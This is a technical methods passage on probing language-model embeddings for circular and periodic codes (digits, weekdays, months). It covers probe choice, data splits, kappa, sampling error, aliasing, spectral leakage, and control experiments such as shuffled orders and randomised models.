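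If the smoothness penalty J wraps around from 9 to 0, it grows with the fourth power of the harmonic k, so it is 16 times as large for the k = 2 wave as for the k = 1 wave. A strong penalty would therefore favor the k = 1 wave and bring back the assumption of a circle.

If the Manifold Probe finds no predictable function, the vectors may contain no linearly readable information about the label, or there may be too few examples. Modell estimates that the probe might need tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, far more than the thousand single-token numbers, and recommends PCA first for smaller datasets. The probe's theory also assumes that the label is independent of everything else in the vector. This is doubtful for last digits, because numbers ending in 0 are more common in text and often serve as rough estimates.

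### How expressive should a probe be?

A small nonlinear probe, such as an MLP with one hidden layer, can combine directions nonlinearly before it predicts the label, so it can read codes that no linear probe can. It can also compute things that the model has not. Suppose a hidden state holds two numbers a and b on separate circles, at angles α and β. Their sum has the angle α + β, whose cosine is cos α cos β − sin α sin β. If a and b vary independently over the whole circle, these products are uncorrelated with the four coordinates cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β, so a linear circular probe for the sum gets an R² of 0. An MLP can approximate the products and so do the addition itself.

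*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* checks whether the probes do the addition themselves. MLP probes at layer 5 recovered the individual digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but no probe could read the sum until much deeper layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have recovered the sum at layer 5 too. This is reasonable evidence that they were not, though later layers might hold the two numbers in a form that is easier to add. The paper concludes only that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result.

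Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argue for simple probes. They trained probes to label parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% and an MLP 97.3%. On a control task, where every word has a random label that a probe can only memorise, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the MLP 92.8%. The MLP's 0.1-point advantage on the real task may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. Restricting the linear probe to ten directions lowered its accuracy only slightly, to 97.0%, but lowered its control score to 64.0%. A circular probe takes this restriction to two directions. But the MLP was clearly more accurate at predicting which word another word depends on, and Hewitt and Liang accept that the simplest probes cannot extract some information.

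Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the best-performing probe available, however complex. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between label and vector, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label. A probe's cross-entropy, its average penalty for assigning low probability to the correct label, is never less than the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. In the prism example, the last digit carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The residue classifier can bring its cross-entropy close to zero, so its bound approaches 3.32 bits. The circular probe gives the same output for every number, so its bound is 0, which is valid but uninformative.

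Under this definition, we know the answer before fitting a probe, because a lookup table can recover the last digit from any set of distinct vectors. Pimentel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sentences and conclude that a perfect probe would give us information about language rather than about the vectors. They concede that simple probes may show how easily later computation can use the information, and they call for a rigorous measure of this. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors. This number includes the bits needed to describe the probe or the extra bits used while learning it.

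Research on periodic structure is mostly about how the information is encoded, so Hewitt and Liang's approach suits it better. If a heavily restricted probe succeeds, most of the structure it uses must already be in the vectors. However, the strongest probe you can train is the right choice for arguing that a model lacks the information in any usable form, because a weak probe can miss information that is there.

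### From question to probe

| Question | Probe | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do the vectors shift steadily as the number grows? | linear regression on the value | digits and remainders may be decodable |
| Can a linear map separate the residue classes? | residue classifier | a nonlinear code |
| Can a linear map place the classes on a ring in a given order? | circular probe, for T ≥ 4 | other harmonics, other orders |
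| Which periods are present? | Fourier probes over many periods | codes that are not waves |
| What shape do the labels form? | Manifold Probe | too few examples, unsuitable basis functions |
| Is the information there in any usable form? | the best nonlinear probe available | a better probe might succeed |

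## Choosing the data, the split and the score

Llama 3's vocabulary has 1,000 single-token numbers, so a probe on its embeddings has at most 1,000 examples, each with 4,096 coordinates in the 8B model. Months provide only twelve labels, and days of the week provide seven. Researchers can write more prompts, but the set of numbers, months or days stays the same. With so few distinct values, the choice of test set and score matters as much as the choice of probe.

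### More dimensions than examples

A linear probe fitted by least squares to 1,000 random vectors with 4,096 coordinates each reaches 100% training accuracy on any labels, even random digits. Random vectors are linearly independent when there are fewer vectors than dimensions, so XW = Y has an exact solution for any labels Y, and least squares finds it.

If you fit the probe to 900 of these vectors and test it on the other 100, the training accuracy is still 100%, but the test accuracy is about 10%, which is chance. The test outputs don't look like failures because they lie roughly halfway out to the circle, with a typical radius of √(900/3,195), or about 0.53, but their angles are random. The held-out R² is about −0.28, which is worse than always predicting the centre.

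A probe with more coordinates than training positions can still generalise if the structure is real. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models sequences from small random processes and used linear probes to predict the probabilities of each process's hidden states. They fitted the probes by least squares to 1,000 positions with 4,096 coordinates each. The best layers had held-out R² values of 0.83 to 0.99, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored very low.

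Training accuracy can't distinguish these two cases. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports training accuracy for a classifier that separates 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 neutral ones. With up to thousands of dimensions, such a classifier could separate almost any two groups of 24 prompts, so the paper adds control classifiers for unrelated topics, such as food versus technology.

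Unpenalised least squares is least reliable when the number of training examples is close to the number of dimensions. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, and 819 of the numbers below 1,000 are single tokens. Ten-fold cross-validation, which holds out each tenth of the data in turn, trains on about 737 of them at a time. With the same number of random 768-dimensional vectors, the held-out outputs would typically lie about 5 units from the centre. Using a ridge penalty or fewer principal components prevents this.

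More training examples can raise a probe's score a lot. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe on 5,376 dimensions scored 0.394 on a control task with about 218 training examples, 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. Which of two probes looks better can also depend on sample size. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) compares a one-feature predictor with a 512-feature linear probe. The one-feature predictor did better on small training sets, and the probe overtook it somewhere between 52 and 100 prompts. A circular probe has fewer weights than a residue classifier, so it could do better on a small dataset for the same reason, even if the classes don't form a ring.

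### What each split tests

| Held out | What a good score supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | the map extends to other numbers in the same range | similarity between neighbouring numbers, if they share a label |
| A block of consecutive numbers | the pattern continues outside the training range | a smooth trend that continues |
| New prompts with familiar labels | each label has a stable position across prompts | a separate stored position for each label |
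| Every example of one label | the positions of the labels follow a rule | with very few labels, side effects of centring |

**Random numbers** are usually held out for testing when the data are number tokens. Levy and Geva trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on 200, and Kantamneni and Tegmark checked their fits with an 80/20 split. Kadlčík and colleagues used 20-fold cross-validation, with a separate validation set to decide when to stop training. Their classifiers chose only among the training numbers during training but among all the numbers during testing, so chance accuracy was about 0.1%.

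A random split is a reasonable test for the last digit, because the neighbours of 583 end in 2 and 4. It is a much weaker test for the hundreds digit, because if 582 and 584 are in the training set, a probe that has learned only the approximate size of 583 will get its hundreds digit right. Balcells and colleagues had a similar problem, because consecutive positions in their sequences had similar labels. When they held out contiguous stretches or whole sequences instead, the R² values changed little, except for some settings in one of their four families of processes.

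**Holding out a block of consecutive numbers** removes these neighbours from the training data. It also helps distinguish similar long periods, whose waves can match over the training range but diverge outside it. The block has to suit the label. For example, holding out 700 to 799 leaves plenty of training examples for every last digit but none for the hundreds digit 7, so a residue classifier could not learn that digit.

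**New prompts with labels seen in training** are a much easier test than the number of prompts suggests. The addition prompts that Feucht and colleagues used have 39,601 combinations of operands but only 397 different sums, so a random split puts nearly every sum in both the training and the test set. A probe could then pass by memorising a position for each sum, so a test for periodic structure should hold out whole sums. Similarly, if the same number appears in several sentences, all of its hidden states should be on the same side of the split.

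Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, held out numbers and also varied the type of text. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on numbers in ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not transfer well to ordinary sentences. A probe's accuracy on a single prompt template is therefore weak evidence of how well it works in other contexts.

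**Holding out labels** tests most directly whether the embeddings form a ring. If they do, a circular probe trained without any number that ends in 7 should still place those numbers near 252°. A residue classifier cannot learn a class it has never seen. Holding out one weekday leaves only six labels, so few that centring alone can affect where the missing day lands.

### Cohen's kappa

An accuracy of 80% is impressive for ten classes but less so for two, where guessing already gives 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. For T classes of equal size and an accuracy A,

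κ = (A − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

The numerator is the improvement over chance, and the denominator is the largest possible improvement. With A = 0.80, κ is 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 for ten classes and 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 for two. Papers often multiply κ by 100.

If the classes have unequal sizes, kappa uses the accuracy expected by chance in place of 1/T. Multiplying each class's share of the true labels by its share of the predictions, then adding up the products, gives this accuracy. A probe that always predicts the largest class then gets a kappa of 0.

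### Scores below chance

Cross-validated kappa can be negative because of how the data are split, as well as because of noise. Suppose two classes have 50 members each and the vectors contain no information about them. If you hold out one example at a time, its class has 49 training examples and the other has 50. A probe that predicts the more common training class is then wrong every time, and κ = −1. Stratified folds avoid this by keeping the class proportions the same in the training and test sets.

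Fu and colleagues report a kappa of −12.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect, for the remainder after division by 7 in GPT-2 XL. That corresponds to an accuracy of 3.3%, well below the 14.3% expected by chance. With 819 numbers, the standard error at chance is only about 1.2 percentage points, so noise is not a plausible explanation.

The likely explanation is that the probe gives a held-out number the labels of training numbers with similar vectors, though this is an inference from arithmetic and not a result in the paper. Numbers that share most of their digits probably have similar vectors. But two numbers that differ in a single digit have the same remainder modulo 7 only if those digits differ by 7, which is true of 3 of the 45 possible pairs of digits, or 6.7%. Different numbers at most six apart never share a remainder. Copying labels from such neighbours would therefore give an accuracy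 well below chance.

Negative scores also occur in other fields when there are few examples and many dimensions. *Distributed Neural Processing Predictors of Multi-dimensional Properties of Affect*, a brain-imaging study, suggests that this effect may be present in classifiers trained on 40 examples with 36,594 dimensions each. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* treats below-chance accuracy as an absence of predictive skill, because one cannot tell from the training data that the predictions will be wrong. It makes sense to read a probe's negative kappa the same way. The vectors may well have structure, but the score is no evidence that a linear map can recover the remainder.

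### Sampling error

With n independent test items, the standard error of an accuracy A is √(A(1 − A)/n). For A = 0.91 and n = 200, this is about two percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 87% to 95%. In base 10, Levy and Geva's probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B. That difference is too small to show that either model has a clearer digit code. Even a perfect score on 200 numbers is compatible with a true error rate of about 1.5%.

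Dividing the standard error of the accuracy by 1 − 1/T gives the standard error of kappa. For two classes, this doubles it.

Cross-validation tests every token once, so with 1,000 tokens the standard error at 91% falls to about 0.9 points. Repeating it with new random seeds averages out the variation between splits but adds no tokens. Fu and colleagues average 30 runs, ten folds for each of three seeds. These runs test each token three times, so treating them as 30 independent experiments would make the result look more precise than it is.

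### Labels that share information

A probe that detects only whether a number is even can narrow the last digit to five options, and guessing among them gives 20% accuracy, twice the chance level. In general, if g divides T and a probe recovers n mod g but nothing else about n mod T, its accuracy is g/T and its kappa is (g − 1)/(T − 1).

| Known | Target | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| n mod 2 | n mod 10 | 20% | 0.11 |
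| n mod 5 | n mod 10 | 50% | 0.44 |
| n mod 2 | n mod 4 | 50% | 0.33 |
| n mod 10 | n mod 100 | 10% | 0.09 |

The third row explains why one of Fu and colleagues' models has a kappa of 34.9 for the remainder after division by 4. Parity alone would give almost exactly this value, which could easily be mistaken for a weak period-4 code. A test for more than parity should use 50% as the baseline instead of 25%.

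For the same reason, high scores at T = 2, 5 and 10 are not three independent findings, since the last digit determines the remainders modulo 2 and 5. But a separate linear probe for parity may still fail. If the digits lie on a single ring in their natural order, even and odd digits alternate around it, and no straight line separates them.

### Whole numbers, digits and degrees

Levy and Geva count a number as correct only if every digit is correct. Their numbers go up to 2,000, so they have up to four digits. If errors in different digits are independent, an all-digits score of 91% corresponds to about 97.7% per digit.

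This scoring penalises bases that need more digits. The number 2,000 has eleven digits in base 2, so at 97.7% accuracy per digit the all-digits score would be only 77%. The scoring can also hide partial success. In bases other than 10, their scores typically did not exceed 0.2. In base 14, where these numbers have three digits, a score of 0.2 would correspond to an average accuracy of about 58% per digit, compared with 7% by chance. Part of that could come from the leading digit, which a probe can often get right from the number's approximate size. Reporting each digit's accuracy alongside the all-digits score shows any partial success and which digits it comes from.

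Accuracy also ignores how far off a wrong angle is. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), which probes models of physical systems, uses the mean absolute angular error instead. The error is the shorter way round the circle from the predicted angle to the true one:

error = min(|θ − θ′|, 360° − |θ − θ′|).

Guessing gives a mean angular error of 90°. Mean angular error and accuracy can disagree. A digit probe that is always 17° off reads every digit correctly. A probe that is 2° off for 90% of the numbers and 150° off for the rest has almost the same mean error, 16.8°, but an accuracy of 90%. The angular error is more informative for long periods, where a few degrees are enough to change the label.

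### The best of many probes

A search over layers, token positions and periods fits many probes, and the best score is partly due to luck. Suppose the true accuracy is 91% in each of 32 layers and their errors on 200 test numbers are independent. The best layer's expected score is then about 95%. Real layers make similar errors, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Levy and Geva's main results avoid this bias by averaging over layers. Their appendix also gives the best layer's score on the same 200 numbers.

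Testing many layers and components can produce correlations by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this on a language model with random weights. It tests many combinations of layer and principal component for a correlation with the sentiment of film reviews, and some pass the usual 5% threshold although the network has learned nothing. The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple comparisons, which, by its own account, these correlations would probably not survive.

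Feucht and colleagues scan 150 periods in each of 32 layers, or 4,800 combinations. With a 5% threshold, about 240 would pass by chance. Their main periods are unlikely to be due to chance, because they fit base 10 and steering along them changes the model's answers. An isolated peak at period 37 in one layer would need much stronger evidence.

One remedy is to choose the layer and period on validation data and report the score on a third set not used for that choice. Nested cross-validation does this repeatedly, with an inner loop for choosing and an outer loop for testing. In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, simulations on pure noise gave over-optimistic scores whenever the procedure pooled training and test data, but scores from nested cross-validation and a simple train/test split stayed at chance. The principal components and the ridge penalty, like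 the mean, have to come from the training data alone.

*Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines*, a study of Alzheimer's diagnosis, found that selection bias depends mainly on how many pipelines researchers compare and how noisy each score is. In small samples, this bias usually accounted for more than half of the apparent progress. The study recommends repeating K-fold cross-validation many times rather than leaving out one example at a time, which gives noisier estimates.

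You can also shuffle the labels B times, repeat the whole search each time, and record the best score. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled best scores that match or beat the real one)/(B + 1). The smallest possible value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 shuffles can give a p-value below 0.05. Testing each of the 4,800 combinations separately, with a threshold of 0.05/4,800, would take about 96,000 shuffles.

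### Aliasing and leakage

Some periods can't be distinguished because n takes only whole values. Waves with frequencies ν and ν + 1 have the same values at every integer, an effect called aliasing. Frequency 1 − ν gives the same values as ν in reverse, so period 10/9 is period 10 run backwards, and no pattern on the integers alternates faster than period 2. At T = 1, the first period in Feucht and colleagues' scan, the cosine is always 1 and the sine always 0, so R² is undefined because both targets are constant.

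Leaving out numbers makes aliasing worse. If a dataset contains only multiples of 5, a period-5 wave is constant, and a period-10 wave alternates between two values, just like a signal for whether a number's position in the list is odd or even. Even when combined, waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 have the same values at 6, 16 and 26, because all three repeat every ten steps.

When T does not divide the number of tokens N, the frequency of a period-T wave falls between two of the Fourier transform's sampled frequencies k/N, and its power spreads over several of them. This is called spectral leakage. With N = 1,000, a pure period-3 wave has its frequency at k = 333⅓, so about 68% of its power appears at k = 333, 17% at k = 334, and the rest further away. Dropping one number gives N = 999, which puts all the power at k = 333. For T = 7, N = 994 works. Fu and colleagues' theorem on spikes and remainders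 also assumes that T divides N.

A steady trend also causes leakage. The transform treats the sequence as if it repeated after the last number, so a coordinate that grows steadily with n has a sudden drop at the end. About 61% of the trend's variance appears at period N, with smaller amounts at N/2, N/3 and so on. Subtracting a fitted straight line from each coordinate keeps the trend from being mistaken for a long-period code.

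Gaps in the vocabulary are a more serious problem. The 819 single-token numbers in GPT-2 leave out some of the numbers from 0 to 999. If the code uses a token's place in the list instead of its value, the phase of every wave shifts after each gap. The safest choice is an unbroken run of numbers whose length is a multiple of T. A probe avoids spectral leakage because its labels come directly from n, although the classes may differ in size by one.

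## Circles produced by the method, and the controls that expose them

A circular probe can put the seven weekdays in calendar order around a perfect circle even if the model stores them in no order. PCA can similarly turn data that merely change slowly into waves and loops. Both effects follow from simple algebra, and most of the controls that expose them take little computation.

### Any order fits

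Take the class means μ₀, μ₁, …, up to μ_{T−1}, and suppose they are affinely independent. This means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding up to 1, or, equivalently, that the T − 1 differences μ_t − μ₀ are linearly independent. Now choose any T points p₀, …, p_{T−1} in the plane. A linear map can send linearly independent vectors anywhere, so there is a linear map L with

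L(μ_t − μ₀) = p_t − p₀ for t = 1, …, T − 1.

The map x ↦ p₀ + L(x − μ₀) is a linear probe with an intercept, and it then sends every μ_t to p_t. The chosen points p_t can place the weekdays around a circle in calendar order, alphabetical order or any other order.

Seven means need only six dimensions for this, and hidden states have thousands. Even seven random vectors will do.

Real prompts add scatter around each mean, which makes some orders harder to fit. If the means differ only slightly along one of the six directions, a map that relies on that direction needs large weights, which also magnify the scatter. An arbitrary order therefore works on new prompts only if the days are well separated in all six directions. With one word per label and a few similar templates, there may be little scatter.

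Reducing the vectors to five principal components, as Engels and colleagues did, removes only one of the six directions. If k components separate the means of T classes, a circular probe on those means has an R² of k/(T − 1), averaged over all orders. For weekdays and five components, this is 5/6, or 0.83. The typical error is 0.41, and an error must exceed 0.43 to change the predicted day. Five components restrict the probe much more for the twelve months, where the average R² is only 5/11, or 0.45.

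### Shuffling the order

One control is to refit the probe with the days in other orders and compare the scores. There are 5,040 ways to place seven days on seven positions. Rotating or reflecting the circle doesn't change a linear probe's score, so 5,040/14 = 360 distinct orders remain. If the calendar order scores best, its p-value is 1/360, or about 0.003. Ten digits have 181,440 distinct orders and twelve months have almost 20 million, so for these we have to test a random sample. Five labels have only twelve distinct orders, too few for a p-value below 0.05.

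This takes hardly any computation. The least-squares solution is Xc⁺Yc, and only Yc changes with the order, so one pseudoinverse serves all 360 fits.

A label-shuffling control should shuffle whole classes rather than individual prompts. If every Monday prompt gets the same new position, the prompts stay grouped by day and only the arrangement of the days changes. Shuffling prompts individually also breaks up these groups, so the probe would be more accurate with the real labels even if the embeddings didn't encode the order of the days.

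The score also has to be one that can differ between orders. When the probe fits every order perfectly, the comparison reveals nothing, and this can happen with a real ring if each day also has a small offset of its own. Held-out R² with a ridge penalty is more sensitive. Another option is to do without the probe and compute the share of the variance among the means that follows the k = 1 wave:

share = (2/T) ‖Σ μ_t exp(−2πit/T)‖² / Σ ‖μ_t − μ̄‖²,

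where μ̄ is the average of the means. The share is 1 for a perfect ring. For seven perpendicular vectors of equal length it is 1/3 in every order, and 1/3 is also the average over all orders for any set of seven means.

Two of the 359 "wrong" weekday orders are harmonics of the right one. The k = 2 wave puts the days in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday, and the k = 3 wave gives Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday. When the means form a ring, they often also contain some of these waves, for example when neighbouring days are similar and all other pairs are equally dissimilar. High scores for these two orders are therefore not evidence against a ring, and it is best to report them separately. Digits and months have one such order each.

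### Finding the ring without labels

PCA doesn't use the day labels, so it can't put the days in calendar order by fitting to those labels. Seven points at random angles have a 1 in 360 chance of being in that order. Checking all ten planes formed by pairs of five components raises the chance to about 1 in 36, so researchers should report how many planes they inspected.

The weekday ring passes this test. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." and applied PCA to the hidden states at the day. The ring appeared in the plane of the second and third components, where differences between days accounted for 96% of the variance. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, close to the even spacing of 51.4°. They also drew a smooth closed curve through the seven day averages in weekday order, but this is weaker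 evidence because such a curve can be drawn through the averages in any order.

Engels and colleagues address this concern in their definition of a multi-dimensional feature, which excludes sets of labels that each have their own direction. They call such a set a mixture. To measure how close a cloud of points is to a mixture, they search for a direction on which as many points as possible project to nearly the same value. If each label has its own direction, projecting onto one label's direction puts all the other labels at zero. They scored 1,000 clusters of sparse-autoencoder directions in GPT-2 on this measure and on whether the coordinates vary independently. The weekday, month and year clusters all ranked in the top 30.

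### Holding out a day

A probe fitted without Sunday may still place it between Saturday and Monday. This suggests a real ring in the embeddings only if the mean used to center them also excluded Sunday.

We can represent the days of the week as seven one-hot vectors. Each day has a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 in the other six, so all days are equally far apart and have no order. We write c_t for the point circle(t), fit the probe by least squares on Monday to Saturday, and test it on Sunday.

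| Mean subtracted | Output for Sunday | Radius | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean of all seven days | c_Sunday | 1 | correct |
| mean of the six training days | −c_Sunday/6 | 0.17 | 180° off |
| none, and no intercept | (0, 0) | 0 | no angle |

Centring on the mean of all seven days makes their vectors sum to zero, so the vector for the held-out day, Sunday, is minus the sum of the other six. The probe fits the six training days exactly, so it sends Sunday to minus the sum of their target points. The seven target points on the circle also sum to zero, so this output is exactly c_Sunday. This holds for any seven affinely independent vectors and for all 360 circular orders of the days. Using more prompts per day doesn't help, because the averages for the seven days still sum to zero after centring.

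If the vectors are centred on the mean of the six training days, Sunday's centred vector is perpendicular to all the centred training vectors. The smallest weights that fit the training data therefore map it to zero, and the probe outputs the average of the training targets. That average is −c_Sunday/6, which is opposite Sunday at a radius of 1/6. With twelve months, the radius would be 1/11.

For a real ring, centring on the training days gives the correct answer at radius 1, so this version of the test does distinguish a ring from unrelated vectors. It is also quite sensitive. If each day's vector has a ring part and a one-hot part in separate coordinates, Sunday lands at the correct angle as soon as the ring accounts for more than one thirteenth of the variance among the days. If the two parts have equal variance, the radius is 0.61. A correct angle therefore shows some ring structure,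 and the radius roughly indicates how much.

The error in the first version is leakage, meaning that information about the test example reaches the fit. With seven days, the mean and the six training vectors determine the seventh, whereas with a thousand numbers, one test vector barely affects the mean. Leave-one-out tests of ordinary classifiers can score below chance for a related reason. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) demonstrates this with random forests and nearest-neighbour models, and describes a dummy model that gets a perfect score.

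Štefánik and colleagues report high accuracy for probes fitted on six days of the week and tested on the seventh. To interpret any such result, readers need to know which days went into the mean and how other orders of the days score under the same procedure.

### Waves from smooth data

Although PCA doesn't use labels, it can create waves of its own. Suppose the embedding of each number is the embedding of the previous number plus a random step. This random walk has no period, and all that neighbouring numbers share is that they are close together. Yet *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives that the k-th principal component of a walk with N steps follows

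cos(πkn/N),

a wave with period 2N/k. The reason is that slow changes account for most of the variance. The first component captures the drift from one end of the walk to the other. The second has to be uncorrelated with it, so it falls and rises again, and each further component turns once more.

Shinn (2023) named such waves phantom oscillations and found them in smooth or slightly shifted signals of the kind neuroscientists record. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn that very different datasets can have similar principal components for this reason. They add that specialised methods don't solve the problem, since jPCA, a variant of PCA designed to find rotations, has found rotations in data that had none.

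Small shifts can even produce a closed loop. Suppose every coordinate has the same single bump z(n), but the bump's position differs slightly from coordinate to coordinate. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through this case for neurons and moments in time. A coordinate with strength a and shift τ is approximately

a·z(n + τ) ≈ a·z(n) + aτ·z′(n),

so PCA finds the bump and its slope as separate components. As n increases, the bump rises and falls while the slope goes from positive to negative. Plotted against each other, they trace a loop that returns to its starting point, although nothing in the data repeats.

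Whether smoothness alone could explain a circle depends on the circle's period. For the numbers 0 to 999, the principal components of a random walk are waves with periods of 2,000, 1,000, 667 and so on. A wave with period 10 would be the 200th component, with about 1/40,000 of the variance of the first. Smoothness could therefore explain slow arches along which numbers increase, such as the two half-circles that Levy and Geva saw in Llama 3, but it can't explain strong waves for the last digit. Token frequencies, however, can produce Fourier spikes at such short periods.

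The first two components of a random walk lie on a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, so they form an arch rather than a circle. Seven weekdays generated this way would have a gap of about 130° between Sunday and Monday, more than twice the largest gap that Gupta and colleagues measured. The ring closes if similarity wraps round the week. One possible source of such similarity is words that co-occur with neighbouring days in text.

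#### Telling phantoms from real periods

In phantom oscillations, each component usually has a different frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance, according to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024). A circle needs two components with the same frequency, a quarter of a turn apart. In one network from *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the first two components both have frequency 35, and plotting them against each other gives a circle. Plotting the first against the third, which has frequency 8, gives a Lissajous curve, the looping figure that two waves of different frequencies make. It therefore helps to plot each component against n before plotting components against each other.

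Kitouni and colleagues had to answer this objection themselves. They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons, and the embeddings of these numbers formed a helix in the top three components. They give two reasons for taking the components seriously:

- The networks kept most of their accuracy when only a small number of components remained and the rest were set to zero.
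- The components show more than slow waves, including a split between even and odd proton numbers.

The even–odd split is the better argument, because smoothness makes neighbouring numbers similar and can't make them alternate. Accuracy with few components is weaker evidence, because phantom components also hold most of the variance of smooth data, and a network would probably keep most of its accuracy with those too. A further experiment in the paper provides stronger evidence by changing the fitted helix and observing the predictions. For instance, stretching the helix along its axis shifted the predictions by a constant amount.

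*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) similarly treats turning points in PCA plots of training as meaningful only because a separate measurement, the loss on unfamiliar data, shows the same trend.

You can also simulate a random walk with the same number of vectors and dimensions, apply the same PCA and compare the plots. To check for digits, you can also subtract from each number's embedding the average embedding over a window of ten consecutive numbers. This removes most of the slow trend and leaves waves of period 10 unchanged, because they average to zero over the window.

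### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks give every word a fixed random label to measure how well a probe can memorise. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang draw the labels from the 45 real tags in their natural proportions. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Barez and colleagues still presented it as a baseline for probes in 2026.

Selectivity can reveal differences that accuracy hides. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes on the first two layers of ELMo and on an untrained network that received the same word vectors:

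| Vectors | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 31.4 |

A probe on layer 2 is hardly more accurate than one on the untrained network. But random labels are much harder to learn from layer 2, which suggests that the probe relies less on recognising individual words and more on what the layer represents about their grammar.

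For periodic labels, the usefulness of a control task depends on how the data are split. If you give every number a random digit and hold out whole numbers, the split already prevents memorisation, and control accuracy is 10% because the training data contain no information about an unseen number's random digit. If the same number appears in both training and test sentences, the control task shows how much memorisation could contribute to accuracy. For weekdays, every day appears in training, and giving the seven days random distinct positions is the same as shuffling their order. A residue classifier then has no selectivity, because it separates the classes equally well whatever their names.

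Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are unlike natural language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in a sentence but always has the same label in the control task. They also point out that the best solution to the control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the stored label for a known word and the most common label for any other. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probed model had random weights, so this accuracy depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. Low selectivity may therefore mean only that the model makes words easy to tell apart.

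Accuracy is also a coarse measure for this comparison. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, cites an example from the earlier work on minimum description length. At one layer, accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control, but transmitting the labels took 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control.

### Randomised models

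Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, because even an untrained network passes on information about its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore compares the scores of three probes on the trained model with their scores on 100 copies of the model with random weights. The p-value follows the same formula as for shuffled labels, with random copies in place of shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value with 100 copies is about 0.01.

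Linear probes were trained on 1,000 sentences to predict whether a film review was positive from the average hidden state in each layer of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the random copies at any layer. Accuracy relative to the random copies did trend upward in the later layers.

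For parts of speech, every layer again did well compared with always choosing the most common tag. Compared with the random copies, only the middle layers remained significant, and the effects were much smaller. The other layers still contain the information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

**Locations of places.** For this test, the random copies of Pythia-160m kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers after them. A linear probe predicted latitude and longitude from the embeddings with an R² of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 by the end of the random layers, but R² in the final trained layers was well above that in the random ones. Of the three results, this is the clearest evidence that the trained layers add something.

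Which weights to randomise depends on the claim. A control for the claim that training produced a weekday ring should randomise all the weights, including the embeddings. A circular probe will usually fit the random copies perfectly too, so its training accuracy is not evidence that the model learned a ring. A control for the claim that a certain layer represents the last digit should keep the trained embeddings and randomise the layers up to that point. The embedding is part of every later hidden state, so the digit may be decodable even if the layers contribute nothing.

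The sum modulo 10 in a prompt like "8+5=" is a better target for this test. The paper suggests labels that a linear probe can't decode from the tokens, and this sum qualifies because it depends on the combination of two numbers. If a probe can decode it from the trained model but not from the random copies, the trained layers have probably done part of the calculation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the vectors as a baseline that takes little compute. They don't work for a linear probe refitted after the rotation, because the weights rotate with the vectors and the score stays the same, with or without PCA or a ridge penalty.

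### The controls in order of cost

The first five controls in the table reuse the saved vectors or simulate new ones. Only the last requires running models again.

| Control | Extra computation | Expected result for a real ring |
|---|---|---|
| PCA plot without labels | one PCA | labels in order, with no large gap |
| Shuffled orders | one pseudoinverse for all orders | real order at or near the top, apart from harmonics |
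| Held-out label | T fits, each with its own mean | correct angle, with a radius well above 0 |
| Simulated random walk | one PCA per simulation | clearly different components |
| Planted circle | one fit per radius and random plane | not applicable: tests the probe itself |
| Random weights | one run over all prompts per copy | trained model scores higher than nearly all copies |

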